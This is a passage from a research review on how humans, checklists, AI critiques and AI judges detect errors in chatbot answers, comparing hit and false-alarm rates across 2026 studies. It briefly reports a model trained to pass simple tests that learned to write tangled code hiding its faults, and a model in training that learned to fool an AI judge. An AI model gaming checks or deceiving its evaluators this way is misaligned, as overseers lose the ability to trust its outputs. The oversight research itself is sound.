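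The raters disagreed with 44% of the false scores (hits) and 10% of the correct ones (false alarms), which corresponds to a sensitivity score, d′, of about 1.1. The online workers who read moral reasoning for Park and colleagues had a d′ of about 1.5 for contradictions and 0.75 for omissions. The tasks are too different to rank the two groups, but these results don't suggest that teaching experience makes someone a much better reviewer. The researchers had also made the raters' task easier by leaving out false scores that could be detected only with outside knowledge. Raters caught 29% of the false scores that were off by two points and 55% of those that were off by four.

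Raters changed only 21% of their scores when the AI was wrong and 17% when it was right. They had already formed an opinion, and keeping it was often the best response to a false score. When they did revise after seeing a false score, only about a sixth of the changes moved towards it. Scoring the videos before seeing the AI's scores may have made raters less likely to be misled, but the experiment had no group that saw the AI's scores from the start.

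These raters were experts in teaching, but not necessarily in the subject of each video. One video about cell division placed the copying of DNA in the wrong phase. The AI caught the mistake, but all 12 raters accepted the explanation as essentially correct, although one remarked that they did not know enough to judge.

### Professionals and outsiders on the same medical answers

In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) had medical professionals, medical students and AI researchers review chatbot answers about cystic fibrosis and children's infections. The reviewers and GPT-5 each went through the answers section by section, marking errors. Where the reviewers disagreed with one another or with GPT-5, doctors and professional fact-checkers separately decided whether the section contained an error.

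| | Errors caught | Flags that were correct | Sound sections wrongly flagged (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One human reviewer | 20–21% | 75–87% | 2–4% |
| GPT-5 | 71–80% | 90% | 5% |

Human reviewers raised few false alarms but missed about four errors in five. Medical professionals, students and AI researchers all missed most of the errors, and the medical professionals caught the fewest. The ranges depend on whether doctors or fact-checkers settled the disputes, and the last column is a rough calculation from the paper's counts.

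The students and AI researchers had to find at least one source to guide their judgments, while the professionals could rely on what they knew. Looking things up may have made up for a lack of training, so the result does not mean that medical training makes people worse at this. The AI researchers were also not fully lay judges, since they lacked medical knowledge but knew how chatbots go wrong.

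GPT-5's lead is large, but probably smaller than the table suggests. Many errors entered the reference list only because GPT-5 had flagged them, and the doctors and fact-checkers read its comments before deciding. When Cecil and Freedman ran GPT-5 again and compared its new flags with the same list, it caught 67–74% of the errors. The human reviewers also had no instructions to check for some of the errors, such as false citations.

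Most ordinary readers form only an overall impression of an answer, and overall impressions were a poor guide to the details. When an answer had one or two sections and every section contained an error, the most common overall rating was "fully accurate".

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten people with no medical training rated the same chatbot answers. The laypeople rated every chatbot favourably and barely distinguished between them. When physicians judged ChatGPT's answers to be more accurate and complete, laypeople tended to find them harder to understand. The study collected ratings of whole answers, which can't be converted into hits and false alarms, and 15 people are too few to support firm conclusions. But if the pattern holds, training chatbots on laypeople's approval could penalise answers for the detail that makes them accurate.

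### Practice and instruction

Training could teach lay judges what to look for and let them learn from their mistakes. Earlier experiments give little reason to expect quick results. Bowman and colleagues' participants barely improved with feedback, and Recchia and colleagues' fell short of the deference baseline even after instruction in questioning. The practised judges in Khan and colleagues' story debates did much better, but they also had advantages other than practice.

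Practice helps when people promptly find out whether they were right and the material contains cues they can learn to notice. The website specialists had years of experience, but more practice cannot help if a page's appearance gives little indication of how visitors will respond. Practice was more promising for the story debates, because judges could learn from feedback not to stop too early.

Feedback requires known answers, which overseers of advanced AI will often lack. Training on older questions of the same kind could help if the model makes similar errors on new ones. Feedback can also make oversight worse. In the study by Jones and colleagues, it taught participants to trust an adviser that then misled them.

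### Checklists

A checklist prompts readers to look for things they would not have thought of, so it should help most with omissions. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) built one from 68 answers that an AI system gave about scientific papers. It lists 20 kinds of error in seven groups, including invented technical content, missing sections and findings credited to the wrong paper.

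Ten scientists then tested the list of errors on answers about papers they had written themselves. They first judged the answers in their own way, and all ten noticed something missing. After working through the list, they also found problems they had overlooked, particularly subtle fabrications and citation errors. One answer sounded expert but explained a diffractive optic in terms of reflection, refraction, absorption and diffusion, leaving out diffraction, the process that makes the component work.

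Surprisingly, people overlooked made-up claims about their own work. But everyone used the checklist on a second look, and a second look without it might also have turned up more errors. The scientists also knew their own work well, and a checklist cannot supply that knowledge. One worried that readers who did not know a paper well would not realize that the answer had ignored an important part of it. To answer the checklist question "Is anything missing?", a lay judge has to know what the answer should include.

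More specific checks can partly solve this problem. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) examines the AI summaries that Google shows above its search results for medical questions. In a general check for incorrect information, 93.4% of the summaries passed. For 2,065 questions, physicians had also named specific false or dangerous claims that an answer should avoid, such as advice to test a patient's blood every two weeks when the drug could become toxic within days. On those questions, 22.2% of the summaries made at least one such claim.

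*When Rubrics Fail* (2026) shows the same contrast for several kinds of medical error, using a measure on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. General criteria scored 0.51 for wrong dosages and 0.50 for wrong thresholds. Criteria that covered the specific error did somewhat better, scoring 0.62 and 0.64. Even the specific criteria did no better than chance for invented evidence.

Neither result shows what an untrained reader would do with such a list. Still, a doctor could write down once the dangerous mistakes for a common question, and thousands of patients could check for them. But the doctor has to foresee the mistakes, so this would work better for familiar questions than new ones.

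### Critiques written by AI

An AI critic, like an opponent in a debate, can point to a suspected error in the specific answer being judged, but a list written in advance cannot.

The video raters did seem to benefit. On scores that the researchers had not tampered with, their average distance from the reference score fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points after they read the AI's scores and comments. Part of this gain may not be real, because the researcher who set the reference scores had read the AI's comments too. Measured against the raters' own original consensus, the gain was 0.05 to 0.10 points. No group rated the videos twice without the AI, so some of the improvement could have come from seeing the videos again.

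Critiques persuade even specialists. The doctors who settled disputes for Cecil and Freedman first judged each section alone, then read the comments from GPT-5 and the human reviewers. They reversed about a third of their initial "no error" verdicts, and when they had been undecided, they almost always reported an error. If the comments were right, they helped the doctors catch errors they had missed. But Cecil and Freedman warn that a compelling but incorrect comment could mislead the doctors, and they did not plant false comments to measure how often that would happen.

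A lay judge knows less than an expert that would help them spot a bad critique, and may accept it without checking, as Elasky and colleagues suspected their AI judges did. A useful critique therefore has to make a claim that the reader can check. A lay reader who cannot tell whether a dosage is right also cannot check a critique that says only "the dosage is too high". If the critique quotes the maximum dose from an official leaflet, the reader can look it up.

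### Solutions written to be checked

Developers could also train the answering model to write solutions that are easier to check. For example, they could reward the model only when its solution is correct and a weaker checker can confirm it. They could also train a second model to write wrong solutions that the checker accepts, then train the checker to reject them. The hope is that people can also follow the steps that a weak checker can follow.

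Both parts of the reward are necessary. Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for writing programs that passed the simple tests human evaluators tended to use, whether or not the programs were correct. The model learned to write tangled code that passed the tests and hid its faults. When they rewarded correctness instead, the model's remaining wrong answers misled people much less.

Developers would also need to measure whether people find more errors, not just which solutions they prefer, because readers in Lim and colleagues' study missed many errors in the most popular format.

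Mathematics allows a stricter version, in which the model writes a formal proof that an ordinary computer program can check line by line, so nobody has to trust the model's reasoning. Chandra and colleagues cite the formal proof that came with OpenAI's 2026 solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. An expert must still confirm that the formal statement expresses the original question, and most medical or legal advice cannot be put in this form.

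### Sending only doubtful cases to people

People's attention is limited, so a system could accept the answers that seem safe and send the rest to human judges. This would also make it easier for the judges to be useful. Suppose an AI gives 1,000 answers, of which 50 are wrong, and a filter marks 200 as doubtful, including 30 of the wrong ones. The judges then see answers that are 85% right instead of 95%. To improve on accepting everything they see, their hit rate has to be more than about 5.7 times their false alarm rate, compared with 19 times without the filter. Seeing errors more often should also keep them more alert.

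That is still too demanding for the participants in Recchia and colleagues' first study, whose hit rate was only about twice their false alarm rate. The doubtful cases are probably harder than average, so a lay judge may do worse on them. The filter helps most when the people reviewing those cases have specialist knowledge or plenty of time. The other 20 wrong answers go through unchecked.

Disagreement between reviewers can be used to choose which sections experts check. Cecil and Freedman sent 834 of 1,741 sections to doctors, nearly all because the first reviewers had disagreed with one another or with GPT-5. The doctors found errors in 692 of them, or 83%. But neither the first reviewers nor GPT-5 had flagged 35 sections in which the researchers had told a chatbot to insert an error. Those 35 reached the doctors only because the researchers knew about the instruction.

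Filtering by the AI's own confidence is riskier. Dooskin had an AI model predict the website tests 16 to 20 times each and treated a lopsided vote as a sign of confidence. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement with the significant results was 0.11 over all tests and 0.31 on the roughly half with a clear vote. Dooskin chose the cut-off for a clear vote after comparing several. In a follow-up that counted only unanimous votes, on tests not used to set the rule, agreement was −0.10, but the 33 predictions were too few to refute the method.

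The unanimous votes also matched the answers from an earlier run on all 31 tests that the two runs shared. So the model was consistent but not reliably right, and 16 of its votes carried only about as much information as two independent ones, much like the votes of the 15 specialists. A filter based on such votes would miss the errors that the model consistently makes.

### Should AI judges replace people?

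If GPT-5 can catch three times as many medical errors as a human reviewer, people may not be needed as judges. Rahman and colleagues repeated their COVID-19 debates with AI judges. Some were copies of GPT-4o, each instructed to adopt the age, education, politics and pandemic beliefs of one human participant. These judges were right 78.5% of the time when the debaters knew their profiles and 77.3% when they did not, compared with 70.1% for people. Without a profile, GPT-4o (69.8%) and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B (70.7%) did no better than people.

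Carro and colleagues seem to report the opposite, since debate helped their human judges but did little for most of their AI judges. The AI judges answered the same kind of questions about unfamiliar science as the human judges, before and after reading a debate.

| AI judge | Right before debate | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
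| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were statistically significant. Gemma, a small model, did worse than chance after reading arguments for both sides.

Rahman and colleagues compare how often judges were right at the end, while Carro and colleagues compare how much the debate changed judges' accuracy. People in the science experiment began at about 48% accuracy, so they had a lot of room to improve. Most of the AI judges began above 80%, so they had little room to improve and many right answers that a debate could talk them out of. Every AI judge in the table except Gemma still finished well ahead of the people, who reached 59%.

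GPT-4o's advantage over people also varied by task. It was a judge in both experiments, and after debate it was right on about 70% of the COVID-19 claims and 85% of the science questions. People scored 70% on COVID-19 and 59% on science. Most people have heard a lot about masks and vaccines and nothing about mirror life, whereas a model may have been trained on text about both. An AI judge's advantage over people on one subject is therefore weak evidence of its advantage on another.

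Telling AI judges to hold a belief had different effects in different experiments. The profiles in the COVID-19 experiment described real people, and the sceptics among them had judged the claims almost as well as everyone else. Carro and colleagues instead told some AI judges to hold a general belief that pointed to the wrong answer. With such a belief, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 13% of the time before the debate and 8% after it. People who actually held the wrong belief improved from 20% to 44% correct. The model may have been following its instructions, so this is weak evidence that AI judges are harder to persuade than people.

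Panels of seven AI judges were no more accurate than panels of three. Requiring three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to reach a consensus lowered their accuracy from 49% to 44%. However, discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64% in panels of seven judges drawn from different models.

The choice of judge depends on more than accuracy on a fixed set of questions. Wang's experiments showed that a model in training can learn to fool an AI judge almost completely. An AI judge may also share the blind spots of the model it is judging, and in the COVID-19 experiment GPT-4o judged arguments that GPT-4o had written. For some questions, such as whether a remark insults a particular group, the people concerned are the best available authority.

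People and AI judges can be more useful together if they make different mistakes, and there is some sign that they do. Rahman and colleagues found that the AI judges with profiles reached the same verdict as the human judges on 66% of the debates, close to the roughly 61% expected if their mistakes were completely unrelated. If the human judges were right 70% of the time overall and the AI judges 78.5%, the verdicts on which they agreed would have been right about 87% of the time. When they disagreed, the AI would have been right about 62% of the time and the person about 38%, so those are the claims most worth sending to a specialist.
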